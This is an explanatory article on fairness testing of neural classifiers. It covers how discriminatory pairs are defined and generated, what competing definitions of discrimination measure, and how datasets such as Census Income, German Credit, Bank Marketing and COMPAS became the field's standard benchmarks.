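# Fairness testing of deep neural networks: how tests are generated and which datasets they use

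## What fairness testing of a neural network is

Fairness testing of a neural network means running a trained network on many inputs to find cases where changing only a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race, changes the network's decision. The networks tested make predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan, earn above a certain sum, or commit another crime. This line of work starts with *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which treats discrimination as a software property that a program can test for automatically. Most later tools keep its basic experiment, which is to run the software twice on inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs.

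### The network under test

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something and returns one label from a fixed list. A training program fits the function to correctly labeled examples. A common dataset in this field is Census Income, a set of US census records from 1994 that many papers call Adult. Each record describes one person and is labeled by whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with 32,561 training records of 13 attributes each. A classifier trained on these records assigns a probability to each of the two labels, and the more likely label is its decision.

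In a feedforward network, data passes through the layers in one direction. The first layer holds the numbers in the record. Every neuron in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. Networks in this literature can be tiny by present standards. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) describe a code-editor extension for fairness testing. Its default network has five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, with about 4,000 parameters in all. They took that shape from earlier fairness-testing papers.

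The loss is a single number that measures the network's error during training. It is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label and large when it gives a high probability to the wrong one. The training program computes the loss on some records, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The weights stay fixed after training, and the fairness tester works on the finished function.

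The gradient supplies those directions. It is the rate at which an output or a loss changes when one number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Training changes the weights, whereas fairness testing changes the input features. Zhang and colleagues give a toy network without activation functions in which the first feature reaches the output by two routes, one with weights 0.5 and 0.5, the other with weights 1.0 and 0.2. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, so raising that feature by 1 raises the output by 0.45. With activation functions, the gradient is accurate only near the current input. It still shows which features would move the decision, and it takes little computation because one backward pass through the layers gives it for every feature at once.

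### Protected attributes and discriminatory pairs

A protected attribute (some papers write "sensitive attribute") is a feature that should not change the decision. The tester chooses it before the test begins, and the right choice depends on the application. In practice, papers mostly use the same few attributes. In their 2022 survey *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found sex or gender in 89 of 100 papers; race, ethnicity or skin tone in 57; and age in 41. Country or nationality came next with 8.

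Two inputs form a discriminatory pair if they differ only in protected attributes and the network makes different decisions about them. An input that belongs to at least one such pair is an individual discriminatory instance (IDI). Zhang and colleagues give an example from the Census Income dataset, the record [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39]. Each number is a code for a category or range. The ninth is sex, with 1 for male and 0 for female, and the last two are weekly working hours and native country. If the ninth number is changed to 0 and the other twelve stay the same, the network's decision changes, so both records are IDIs.

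In the search that found this pair, the starting input, called the seed, was a real row of the dataset. Changing the sex in that row did not change the decision. The program then altered five other fields, including the working hours, which went from 40 to 41, and the altered record was an IDI.

To establish that, the program ran a discrimination check, which tries every other value of the protected attribute and compares the decisions. For sex in this dataset, the check takes one extra run. The number of runs multiplies when a tester protects several attributes together. With the 71 ages, 5 races, 2 sexes and 42 countries that Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari count in Census Income, a single record has 29,819 counterparts. Most studies avoid the problem by testing one protected attribute at a time, as Du and Chen note in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025).

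Discriminatory pairs violate individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Group fairness instead compares the rates of a decision between groups. If a lending program approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, the gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points.

Either kind of test can miss what the other finds. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank whose software lends to a random 30% of applicants of one race and to the 30% of the other race who have the most savings. The group gap is zero, but the software applies a different rule to each race. They also report that in 2016 Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, although it did not explicitly consider race. Other inputs correlated with race, so comparing rates would have shown the gap, but a test on pairs would have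 passed because there was no race field to swap.

The income labels in Census Income already differ between men and women. *FairTest* (2015), an earlier tool that looks for statistical associations between outcomes and protected attributes, reports that 89% of women and 70% of men are in the lower income class. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would favour men as a group, regardless of how it treated individual pairs.

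Published figures on this contrast need careful reading. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari report that all 200 records they tested from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 records for predicting credit risk, were individually discriminatory, while a ratio of 0.94 satisfied the four-fifths rule, a US convention that treats ratios below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Their individual score averages the network's probabilities over the values of the protected attributes and measures how uncertain that average is. It does not count changed decisions, so the 100% is not a count of IDIs. An applicant with a 65% chance of approval at every age and for both sexes would score about 0.93 out of 1, far above the threshold of 0.1. Some of the 100% may therefore reflect only the network's uncertainty about most applicants.

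### What the field takes from software testing

Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a system that makes it violate the fairness conditions it should meet. Fairness testing is any activity that reveals such bugs by executing the code. This definition excludes reading the code by hand and proving mathematically that no bug exists. The bug may originate in the training data or the training program, but most techniques look for it in the finished model.

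Every test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the test failed. The oracle for a sorting program is simple, since anyone can check whether a list is in order. For a loan applicant, nobody can state the correct decision with certainty, and an invented applicant will never repay or default. Testers faced this problem long before machine learning and worked around it by checking how a program's outputs relate to each other. A programmer who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that sin(x) and sin(π − x) are equal, and if they differ, the program has a bug. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Discriminatory pairs provide one for classifiers. Galhotra and colleagues point out that the comparison of the two outputs is itself the oracle, so the whole test can run without a human judge.

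A failed test does not show which of the two decisions was right, if either was, or whether the difference between them is objectionable. Galhotra and colleagues note that discrimination in their sense is not always bad, since software that recognises cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. Testers make the moral judgement when they choose the protected attributes, before running any tests. For group fairness tests, they must also decide how large a gap between groups counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues consider a gap of exactly zero too strict a requirement and say the right threshold is hard to determine.

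A generator is a program that produces test inputs, in this field inputs intended to be IDIs. Some generators start from seeds taken from a dataset. Others need only a schema, a list of the fields and the values each may take. A black-box generator submits records and reads the model's answers, while a white-box generator also uses the model's internals, such as its gradients or neuron activations. An outside auditor usually has only black-box access, while the team that trained the network can use either kind of generator. Chen and colleagues classed 53 of their 100 papers as black-box and 47 as white-box, though they also counted a method as white-box if it needed the training data.

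### Why testers generate their inputs

Discriminatory pairs are hard to find in existing data because two real people rarely match on everything except one protected attribute. Group fairness is easier to test with existing data, since any dataset that includes both men and women allows a comparison of rates. Chen and colleagues use this difference to explain why nearly all techniques for generating tests aim at individual fairness, even though they counted as many papers on group fairness as on individual fairness (46 each, with 8 covering both).

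A tester can make the missing partner by copying a real record and changing its sex. This covers only the people in the file, and it can miss failures close to them. In the Census Income example, the real row passed the check but a close neighbour failed it. Across the datasets that Du and Chen studied, the number of possible distinct records ranges from 9.2 million to 4.13 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the largest being for KDD, which has 19 features. A computer that checked a million records a second would finish the smallest set in about nine seconds and the largest in roughly 130 years. Checking every possible record is therefore practical for the smallest set, but a generator can test only a tiny fraction of the largest, so its usefulness depends on which records it chooses.

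Testers also want many IDIs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few are enough to prove that discrimination exists but not to remove it, because the usual remedy is to retrain the network with the generated cases added.

Whether tests should cover the whole space is debatable. Many of the possible records may not describe any real applicant, so a count of IDIs across the full space does not show how many real applicants the network treats differently. A bank might reasonably care only about applicants who resemble its customers. Galhotra and colleagues accept that measuring discrimination among such applicants is useful, but they warn that restricting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination that a wider test would expose.

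### How the field grew

The 2017 paper tested 20 software systems, 12 of which came from earlier work that aimed to avoid discrimination. Even techniques designed to remove discrimination failed in many situations, in the worst case discriminating against 98% of one part of the input space. Other software engineers began working on the problem within a year or two, and the focus then shifted from simpler models to deep networks.

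The best count of the research that followed is in the later version of the survey, for which Chen and colleagues spent March to May 2023 collecting papers. Database searches returned 7,674 results, of which 67 were relevant. The team found 25 more papers by following citations and 8 more by contacting authors, for a total of 100. Of these, 89% had appeared since 2019. Software engineering venues published 49% and artificial intelligence venues 42%.

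Most fairness testing papers from software engineering venues use tabular data (79%, against 55% of all papers in the collection). Text appears in 17% of the software engineering papers and images in 8%, compared with about 24% each across the whole collection. Test generators from this community therefore suit records with a modest number of columns much better than photographs or free text.

The survey's collection ended in May 2023, and later counts differ in scope. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, updated their search in September 2025 and selected 95 studies on software fairness of every kind, 38 of which concern the testing stage. *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2026) maps publications from 2010 to 2025 and includes 67 studies, 20 of them on testing, with a peak of 14 studies in 2022. The selection rules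 also differ, so these smaller totals are weak evidence that the field is shrinking. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched a single database and dropped papers of fewer than eight pages. New tools were still coming out in October 2026, when a software engineering conference in Munich included FairLint-DL. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found little collaboration with industry in software fairness research as a whole, and judged its readiness for practical use to be low to medium.

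## Deciding what counts as discrimination

Most fairness testing tools use the same definition of a violation, and readers need to know it to interpret a published count of violations. Other reasonable definitions classify the same record differently. The standard definition is narrow and has two well-known weaknesses.

### The standard definition and its cost

Write a record as x = (u, p), where p holds the values of the protected attributes and u holds everything else. D(x) is the network's decision. The record is an IDI if there is another combination of protected values, p′, for which

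D(u, p) ≠ D(u, p′)

A network is fair in this sense if no possible record is an IDI. Galhotra and colleagues also define a score for how often a network discriminates, which is the fraction of all possible records that are IDIs.

Records that share the same u form a family. If the network gives different decisions to any two members of a family, every member is an IDI, because at least one other member received a different decision. If the tester protects sex, race and age, each family in Census Income has 2 × 5 × 71 = 710 members, and a network that rejects one member and accepts the other 709 produces 710 IDIs. IDI counts from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies protect the same attributes.

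For a family of 710 inputs that differ only in protected attributes, the discrimination check takes up to 709 extra runs per record, or about 7.1 million for 10,000 records. The procedure of Galhotra and colleagues stops at the first changed decision, so many violations take only a few runs to confirm, but a record that passes always needs all 709.

Testing each attribute separately takes only 1 + 4 + 70 = 75 extra runs per record, but it can miss discrimination that appears only when attributes change together. Suppose a network approves applicants who score 0.5 or more, and one applicant scores 0.56. Changing her sex lowers the score to 0.53, changing her race lowers it to 0.52, and changing both lowers it to 0.49, so only the combined change leads to a rejection. Galhotra and colleagues prove that protecting an additional attribute can never reduce the fraction of IDIs, so the fraction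 found for sex alone is a lower bound on the fraction for sex and race together.

### One record under five definitions

The table applies five definitions of discrimination to a hypothetical example with invented scores. A network trained on Census Income predicts a high income when its score is at least 0.5. It gives 0.52 to a married man who works 45 hours a week and whose relationship field is "husband".

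| Definition | What the tester compares | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pair | The same record with sex changed | 0.49, so the decision changes | Fails |
| Score threshold of 0.05 | The same record with sex changed | 0.49, a difference of 0.03 | Passes |
| Fairness through awareness | A man who works 44 hours, at a distance the tester set to 0.02 | 0.47, a difference of 0.05 | Fails |
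| Counterfactual fairness | Sex changed, "husband" changed to "wife", hours changed to 41 | 0.55, so the decision stays the same | Passes |
| Statistical parity | The rate of high-income predictions for all men and all women | 25% and 8% | The network fails, but there is no verdict on this man |

A score threshold counts a large enough change in the network's probability as discrimination, whether or not the decision changes. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance of 0.05, following an earlier verification tool called Fairify. The man in the table passes this test because his score moves by only 0.03. Another man whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.60 would fail it, but pass the standard test. Which test is better depends on how the organisation uses the score. A bank that sets interest rates from it should worry about the second man, but if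 the score only decides who gets a loan, only the first man loses something. Some software has no yes-or-no output. For a ranked list of hotels, Galhotra and colleagues note that someone who knows the domain has to decide how large a difference matters.

Fairness through awareness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. The tester first defines a distance between any two people, and the difference between their outcomes must not exceed it. This applies even to two people of the same sex and race, as in the table. The standard definition is a special case in which records that differ only in protected attributes are at distance zero and all other pairs are unrestricted. Under the standard definition, the tester doesn't have to decide how similar a 44-hour week is to a 45-hour one, but a network can treat near-identical people very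 differently as long as it does so for every sex and race.

Counterfactual fairness starts from a causal model, a set of assumptions about which features influence which others. The tester changes the protected attribute and every feature it causes. In the example, the model includes an effect of sex on working hours. A tester who rejected that assumption would leave the hours at 45 and might get a different verdict. Many testing papers, however, call a record "counterfactual" when they have changed only the protected attribute, including *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025). Du and Chen's tool CausalFT uses a relaxed form of the pair definition.

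Statistical parity, the form of group fairness that compares rates of favourable decisions, can give very different results from the pair test on real data. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) trained a logistic regression, a simpler model than a neural network, on Census Income and then changed the sex in every record. The prediction changed for 11% of records, while the rates of high-income predictions for men and women differed by 21 percentage points. When they changed race instead, 3% of predictions changed, while the rates for the racial groups differed by 16 points.

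Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between groups can never exceed the fraction of IDIs across the full space of possible records, in which every combination of the other features occurs equally often for each sex. Any gap there must come from changes in the sex field. In census data, men and women also differ in hours, occupation and much else, and these differences can widen the gap without producing any discriminatory pairs. The gap can therefore exceed the fraction of IDIs, as it does here, where it is about twice as large for sex and five times as large for race.

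### Networks that never receive the attribute

A network that, like Amazon's delivery software, never receives the protected attribute automatically passes the standard test, even if other features act as proxies for that attribute.

In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) deleted the protected columns from the training and test data of five datasets, including Census Income and German Credit, and trained logistic regressions on the rest. They measured group unfairness as the gap between groups in true positive rate (the share of people with a positive label whom the model classifies as positive), and also as the average of that gap and the gap in false positive rate. Both measures stayed almost the same after the deletion. The paper gives no figures for this trial, and a logistic regression is only indirect evidence about neural networks, but the result is a reason not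 to assume that deleting protected attributes makes a model fair.

The explanation is less clear. Chakraborty and colleagues first suspected stand-in features, but after checking the correlations between columns, they concluded that the cause was unfair labels from past decisions. That could explain their result, because both of their measures compare predictions with the labels. But unfair labels alone could not explain a gap in approval rates, because a model without the sex column can approve men more often only if the remaining columns differ between men and women. Checking correlations may also miss columns that are each weakly related to sex but reveal it together. In Census Income, one column is often enough, because the values "husband" and "wife" in the relationship field reveal a person's sex.

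One reply is that the pair test correctly detects whether the network uses the attribute directly, which is a narrow question, and that a tester should run a group test as well. Galhotra and colleagues provide for this with apparent discrimination, their term for the group or pair score computed only on records that represent the software's actual users. If a bank considered only income and savings, and its older customers had more of both, the group score would still show a gap between age groups, and someone would have to judge whether that gap was acceptable.

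Another option is to protect the stand-in as well, for example by changing postcode and race together. That makes families larger, and it treats any use of the postcode as discrimination, even when there is a good reason for it. Testing studies usually keep the protected attribute among the network's inputs because the tests work by changing it. Monjezi and colleagues say that their method cannot assess a model that lacks this input.

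### Pairs that describe nobody

Changing the man in the table to a woman while leaving "husband" in the relationship field produces a record that is contradictory under the dataset's categories. The training data contained almost no such records, so the network's score for this one may be close to arbitrary. A changed decision could then be a side effect of the contradiction rather than evidence of discrimination. If the network relies on "husband" to identify men, changing only the sex field leaves that signal in place, and the test may fail to detect that the network treats husbands and wives differently.

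Such pairs work as controlled experiments. Only one input changes, so that input must have caused any change in the decision, and the tester needs no theory of how sex affects marriage or work. This is a good reason to accept the pair as evidence about the network's function, but it does not show that any real applicant would receive a different decision. Showing that would require plausible records, which many generators do not guarantee. Monjezi and colleagues list the validity of changed records among the assumptions behind their results.

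A tester can remove the contradiction by also changing "husband" to "wife". The test then no longer isolates sex, because the network may be responding to either field. Changing both fields is a step towards counterfactual fairness and raises the same question of which other features should change.

### Measuring the worst case

An IDI is a yes-or-no finding, but a tester may also want to know how badly the network can treat someone. Monjezi and colleagues measure this by changing the protected attribute in a person's record and subtracting the original score from the new one. A positive difference means the person would have done better in the other group. Earlier work averaged these differences, and an average can hide a few very large ones.

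Their method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models rare maxima such as the hottest temperature of a summer. The program computes the difference for every record in one group and looks at the 10 to 50 largest values. If these are too spread out relative to their average, the data do not support a reliable estimate of the worst case. The program then generates more records resembling that group and tries again, for up to 20 minutes. Finally it fits an extreme value distribution to the 50 largest differences. The location of this distribution, μ, serves as the group's expected worst case. The measure, extreme counterfactual discrimination, is the gap between the groups:

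ECD = μ(unprivileged) − μ(privileged)

For a six-layer network trained on Census Income, the average difference was −0.04 for white people and 0.03 for Black people, a gap of 0.07. The expected worst cases were 0.15 and 0.28, a wider gap of 0.13. Based on the fitted distribution, the largest disadvantage expected over the next 2,000 decisions was 0.16 for a white person and 0.47 for a Black person.

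The full experiment covered ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with four types of model for each. The extreme value distribution was usable for 76 of the 80 groups. Monjezi and colleagues counted a gap above 0.05 as discrimination. They found it in 10 of the 40 models when they used averages and in 19 when they used worst cases, including eight of the ten neural networks. Nobody can check the worst-case estimates independently, because the true worst case is unknown and the largest difference in the available data gives only a lower bound.

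ECD is a difference between groups, so it can mislead unless the worst-case value for each group is reported with it. When the researchers retrained the census network with a common method for reducing average group differences, the expected worst cases rose to 0.84 for white people and 0.77 for Black people. Changing race could now move some people's scores across most of the range, yet the gap between the groups had shrunk from 0.13 to −0.07.

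### Counting distinct outcomes

Akash and colleagues measure how severe discrimination is within a family. They divide the range of scores from 0 to 1 into steps of 0.05, run the network on the family's members, and count the steps that contain at least one score. This count, k, ranges from 1, when the scores are nearly equal, to 20, when every step contains a score. They call a family with several groups of scores a discrimination cluster.

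Their tool, HyFair, first uses a mathematical solver to look for two relatives whose scores differ by more than 0.05. It then looks for larger values of k with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They tested 20 networks of 10 to 318 neurons, 12 trained on Census Income and 8 on Bank Marketing, a dataset for predicting whether a client will subscribe to a bank's service. In four-hour searches, the average maximum k ranged from 16.5 to 20 for the census networks and from 6 to 9 for the six bank networks they searched.

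They left out the other two bank networks because the solver had certified them as fair, but in the same paper Fairify found violations in both. In one, the scores occupied about five steps on average, a spread too wide for the 0.05 tolerance to explain. That network's certificate is therefore hard to accept without further checking.

The count k is useful for choosing which failures to examine. In one census network, the search found an average of 2,245 violating records, of which only about four reached the maximum k of 19. The count can also reveal damage that the total number of violating records would miss. After retraining, one bank network's violating records fell from 1,608 to 264, but its maximum k rose from 6 to 9.

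A high k does not always mean serious harm. A family with scores spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.95 has a k of about 8, although every member gets the same decision at a cutoff of 0.5. A family split between 0.10 and 0.90 has a k of only 2, yet some of its members lose the favourable decision because of a protected attribute. Fixed steps can also separate nearly equal scores, such as 0.499 and 0.501. Family size matters too, and the paper gives it as 90 in one place and 20 in another. If a family occupies 19 steps, nearly all its members have distinctly different scores when there are 20 of them, but many must share a step when there are 90.

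### Testing whether a group gap is due to chance

In a group test, the sampled groups will rarely have exactly the same average outcome, even if the model is fair. A significance test estimates whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. Most significance tests for fairness are for classifiers. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) presents one for regression models, which predict a number such as an exam grade.

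The tester first chooses a fairness criterion, such as equal average predictions or equal average errors across groups. The test statistic, T, is the squared Wasserstein distance from the observed data to the nearest distribution on which the model would meet that criterion. Wasserstein distance is the smallest total effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort increases with the amount of data moved and the distance it moves. The calculation allows features and labels to change but keeps each person's group fixed.

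For a linear model and equal average predictions, the formula of Li and colleagues simplifies to

T = p₀p₁Δ² / ‖ρ‖²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the data, Δ is the gap between their average predictions, and ‖ρ‖ is the length of the vector of model coefficients. With equal groups, a gap of one grade point and a coefficient length of 2, T is 0.25 × 1 / 4 = 0.0625. Its square root, 0.25, is how far each person's features would have to move. The tester multiplies T by the number of records and compares the result with a scaled chi-squared distribution, which describes how large it could become by chance. In this simplest case the coefficients cancel, and the procedure becomes the ordinary large-sample test for a difference between two averages. The extra machinery is useful for other criteria and for nonlinear models.

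On synthetic data, the test produced fewer false positives than permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see what gaps arise by chance. On student records, it found statistically significant gender disparities across several models. A significant result means only that the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance. With enough records, the test will detect a gap too small to matter. It also does not identify any individual whom the model would have treated differently had they belonged to another group.

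## The shared datasets and how they became standard

Researchers usually try out a test generator on networks they have trained on public datasets. Four tabular datasets recur in the literature: Census Income, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS. Studies of text use online comments, film reviews, tweets and artificial sentences. Most of the details in the table below come from the survey by Chen and colleagues, the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and *Tackling Documentation Debt* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), which documents more than 200 datasets from research on algorithmic fairness.

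| Dataset | Origin | Size | Label | Attributes that testers protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | US census records, 1994 | 48,842 people, 13 features | Income above $50,000 or not | Sex, race, age |
| German Credit | Borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 people, 20 features | Good or bad credit | Sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | Clients of a Portuguese bank, 2008–2010 | 45,211 people, 16 features | Subscribed to a term deposit or not | Age |
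| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2016 | 6,167 to 10,577 people, 14 features | Reoffended or not | Sex, race, age |
| Wikipedia Comments | Wikipedia discussion pages | About 127,000 comments | Toxic or not | Religion, country, ethnicity, race |
| Jigsaw Comments | Public competition run by Jigsaw and Google | About 313,000 comments | Six kinds of toxicity, or none | Religion, country, ethnicity, race |
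| Equity Evaluation Corpus | Sentences built from templates, 2018 | 8,640 sentences | None | Sex, race |
| IMDB | Film reviews, 2011 | 50,000 reviews | Positive or negative | Gender, country, occupation |
| Sentiment140 | Tweets, 2009 | 1.6 million tweets | Positive or negative | Gender, country, occupation |

### Four tables of records

Barry Becker extracted Census Income from the 1994 census database, and researchers have used it to benchmark learning algorithms ever since. Its features include education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours and capital gains. Papers give different sizes because they use different parts of it. Zhang and colleagues use the 32,561 training records, two thirds of the full set. Du and Chen (2024), in *Contexts Matter*, use 45,222 records because they required datasets without missing values. That is 7.4% fewer than the full 48,842, consistent with the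 estimate by Fabris and colleagues that roughly 7% of the records are incomplete.

The choice of census data version can change whether a model appears to discriminate mainly by sex or by race. Themis, the 2017 tool of Galhotra and colleagues, came with a smaller census sample in which high and low earners were about equally common. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, trained one logistic regression on the 32,561 records and another on 15,360 from Themis. They generated 1,000 test inputs for each protected attribute. With the larger set, 462 inputs were IDIs for sex and 175 for race. With the smaller set, 176 were IDIs for sex and 609 for race.

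The 1,000 people in German Credit all received loans, so the data contains no rejected applicants. The label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time, and the features include credit history, housing and years in employment. The dataset has a larger share of bad loans than the bank had, which makes the two labels less uneven. There is no race column. One column combines sex with marital status, and Fabris and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from it.

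Galhotra and colleagues sampled 600 records from German Credit, with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues described German Credit as a dataset of 600 records, so they seem to have used the sample in place of the original. Their network classified it with 100% accuracy. No bank predicts repayment that well, so the network had most likely memorised its training records.

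Bank Marketing covers clients whom a bank phoned to sell term deposits, which are savings locked away for a fixed period. Testers treat only age as a protected attribute. The model's decision matters less to clients than a loan decision would, since those it rejects may only miss a sales call. Chen and colleagues list 30,488 records, probably from a cleaned version of the dataset.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset to audit the tool for racial bias. Galhotra and colleagues cite ProPublica's finding that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

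Fairness testers use the COMPAS data to train their own networks to predict reoffending, so an IDI in such a network is not evidence about the commercial tool. One example is *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), which presents I&D, a method for giving existing generators better starting inputs. The paper reports deleting the commercial tool's risk score before training because the score would have revealed the label. Researchers clean the dataset in different ways, and no procedure has become standard. This paper lists 10,577 records, while Du and Chen have 6,172.

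Some studies also encode the tables in the same way. Zhang and colleagues sort ages, hours and other numbers into ranges and give each range a code, and I&D does the same. The discrimination check then takes less computation because age has fewer values to try, but it can't detect differences in treatment between people in the same range.

Encoding also turns unordered categories into numbers, which occasionally gives odd results. In the encoded census file, valid codes for country of origin go up to 39, and 100 means the country is missing. The seed in Zhang and colleagues' running example has a missing country. Their search lowered the code by one to 99, which is invalid, and then cut it to 39, so the person's country of origin changed from unknown to a specific country.

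### Protected attributes in free text

Wikipedia Comments and Jigsaw Comments both contain remarks from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 80 words long on average. The network has to recognise toxic remarks, such as insults and threats.

Comments, unlike tables, have no column for sex or race, so someone has to decide which words count as values of a protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues compiled lists by hand for religion, country, ethnicity and race. Their country list has 160 entries, so if a comment contains "France", the discrimination check tries each of the other 159 names in its place. They consider the work manageable because the lists can be reused for other datasets.

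A comment can also name several countries. Trying every combination for two names would take 160² − 1 = 25,599 extra runs. The published procedure replaces one word at a time, which takes only 2 × 159 = 318. But if a comment mentions France twice, each test changes only one of the mentions, and the comment may no longer make sense.

A comment can serve as a seed only if it contains a listed word, so the lists determine what a test can find. For Wikipedia Comments, Zhang and colleagues wanted up to 1,000 seeds per attribute but had only 450 with a race word and 358 with a religion word. A list can also match words that do not refer to a group, such as "Turkey" in a recipe or "white" before "wine".

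It can also miss group words. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, ethnicity is the protected attribute and the comment mentions "Jews" and "African Americans". Their program swaps "African" for other ethnicities, as intended, but it treats "Jews" as an ordinary word and replaces it with "Gypsies" from a list of similar words. Both comments in the final pair contain "Gypsies", so they still differ only in the protected word. But the replacement, which was meant to be a small change of wording, has turned a remark about one minority into a remark about another.

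The Equity Evaluation Corpus avoids most of these problems because its sentences come from templates with a slot for a person. A tester can compare the sentiment scores of "My sister feels angry" and "My brother feels angry" without searching for group words. However, the sentences are much shorter and simpler than most real text.

IMDB and Sentiment140 contain real text, so testers have to find the group words in it. Sentiment140's labels were assigned automatically from the emoticons in its tweets, not by human readers. Chen and colleagues also list a dataset called Large Movie Review, which, like IMDB, has 50,000 reviews. It is almost certainly IMDB under another name, so counting both would count the same dataset twice.

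### How one tool's datasets became the next tool's

The datasets for the first fairness testing tool came from earlier research on fair algorithms. Galhotra and colleagues tested four systems whose developers had tried to avoid discrimination. They obtained the code for three, rebuilt the fourth, and trained all four on Census Income and German Credit, the datasets used in the earlier research. They also followed that research in choosing sex and race as the protected attributes. They cited the COMPAS case as motivation but did not test anything on its data.

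Two more tools followed in 2018. Agarwal and colleagues presented Symbolic Generation, which builds a simple approximation of the model and uses it to choose new inputs. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented Aequitas, which searches around the IDIs it has already found. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF, a generator that follows gradients. The 2021 paper extended ADF to text.

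| Work | Datasets | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, Galhotra and colleagues, 2017 | Census Income, German Credit | Others had already used both, in fairness research and elsewhere |
| Symbolic Generation, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018 | Census Income and German Credit, each in the original and the Themis version; Bank Marketing; US Executions; Fraud Detection; Car Rentals | Public fairness benchmarks; models with known biases |
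| Aequitas, Udeshi and colleagues, 2018 | Census Income | None given |
| ADF, Zhang and colleagues, extended version of 2021 | Census Income, German Credit, Bank Marketing, Wikipedia Comments, Jigsaw Comments | Earlier testing tools had used the tables; earlier fairness research had used the comments |
| I&D, 2022 | Census Income, COMPAS, Bank Marketing | Common in research on software fairness |
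| Study of test conditions, Du and Chen, 2024 | Twelve tables, including the four common ones | Public, from varied fields, without missing values, and in use by more than one peer-reviewed paper |

Most of these reasons are that earlier work had used the dataset. For each table in their experiments, Zhang and colleagues name an earlier testing tool that had used it. This is reasonable for a paper that compares a new tool with older ones, but it means each choice of dataset influences the next. Themis used two tables because earlier fair algorithms had used them. Agarwal and colleagues added Bank Marketing, and later work kept using it.

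Their other additions were small tables that did not become standard: US Executions (1,437 records), Fraud Detection (1,100) and Car Rentals (486). Chen and colleagues found only one paper each on predicting executions, fraud and car rentals, so it appears that no other paper in their collection used these tables.

I&D used COMPAS, as Fairway had, out of concern that retraining a network might not help if the generated cases outnumbered the original records. That would have been a serious problem with German Credit, where ADF generated 233,664 IDIs for age from a dataset of 600 records.

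Newer papers still use the same core datasets. In 2025, Akash and colleagues used Census Income and Bank Marketing, and Monjezi and colleagues also used Census Income. In 2026, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari used Census Income and German Credit. Exceptions include the KDD census data that Du and Chen used in 2025 and the student records in the 2026 regression study by Li and colleagues.

### How concentrated the field is

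Chen and colleagues counted the tasks in the 100 fairness testing papers they surveyed, and a paper could count towards several tasks. Income prediction appeared in 49 papers, credit risk in 33, reoffending or other crime in 26, and bank deposits in 24. Face recognition and facial analysis came next with 16. Sentiment analysis, which IMDB, Sentiment140 and the Equity Evaluation Corpus are used for, appeared in 8.

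Only one paper in the survey dealt with detecting toxic comments. Zhang and colleagues call Jigsaw Comments a common benchmark in fairness research, but it was not common in fairness testing when the survey's paper collection ended in 2023, and no text dataset had become a standard like Census Income.

Researchers had other datasets to choose from. The survey lists 48 public ones, including 21 tabular and 14 text datasets, although some are small or very specialised. Of the 28 tasks it counts, 13 appeared in only one paper each.

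Fairness research as a whole also relies on a few datasets, but the most used ones are somewhat different. Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles published in machine learning, data mining and fairness venues between 2014 and mid-2021. Census Income appeared in 118 of them (21%), COMPAS in 81 (15%), German Credit in 35 (6%) and Bank Marketing in 19 (3%). More than 100 datasets appeared only once.

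The contrast is sharpest for Bank Marketing. It is the only dataset for deposit prediction in the survey by Chen and colleagues, so about 24% of fairness testing papers probably used it, compared with 3% of articles in the wider field. The two collections cover different years and venues, but a gap this large suggests that testing researchers mainly took the dataset from one another. The other tasks cannot be compared as directly because a paper on credit risk, for example, may have used a newer table of 30,000 credit card clients instead of German Credit.

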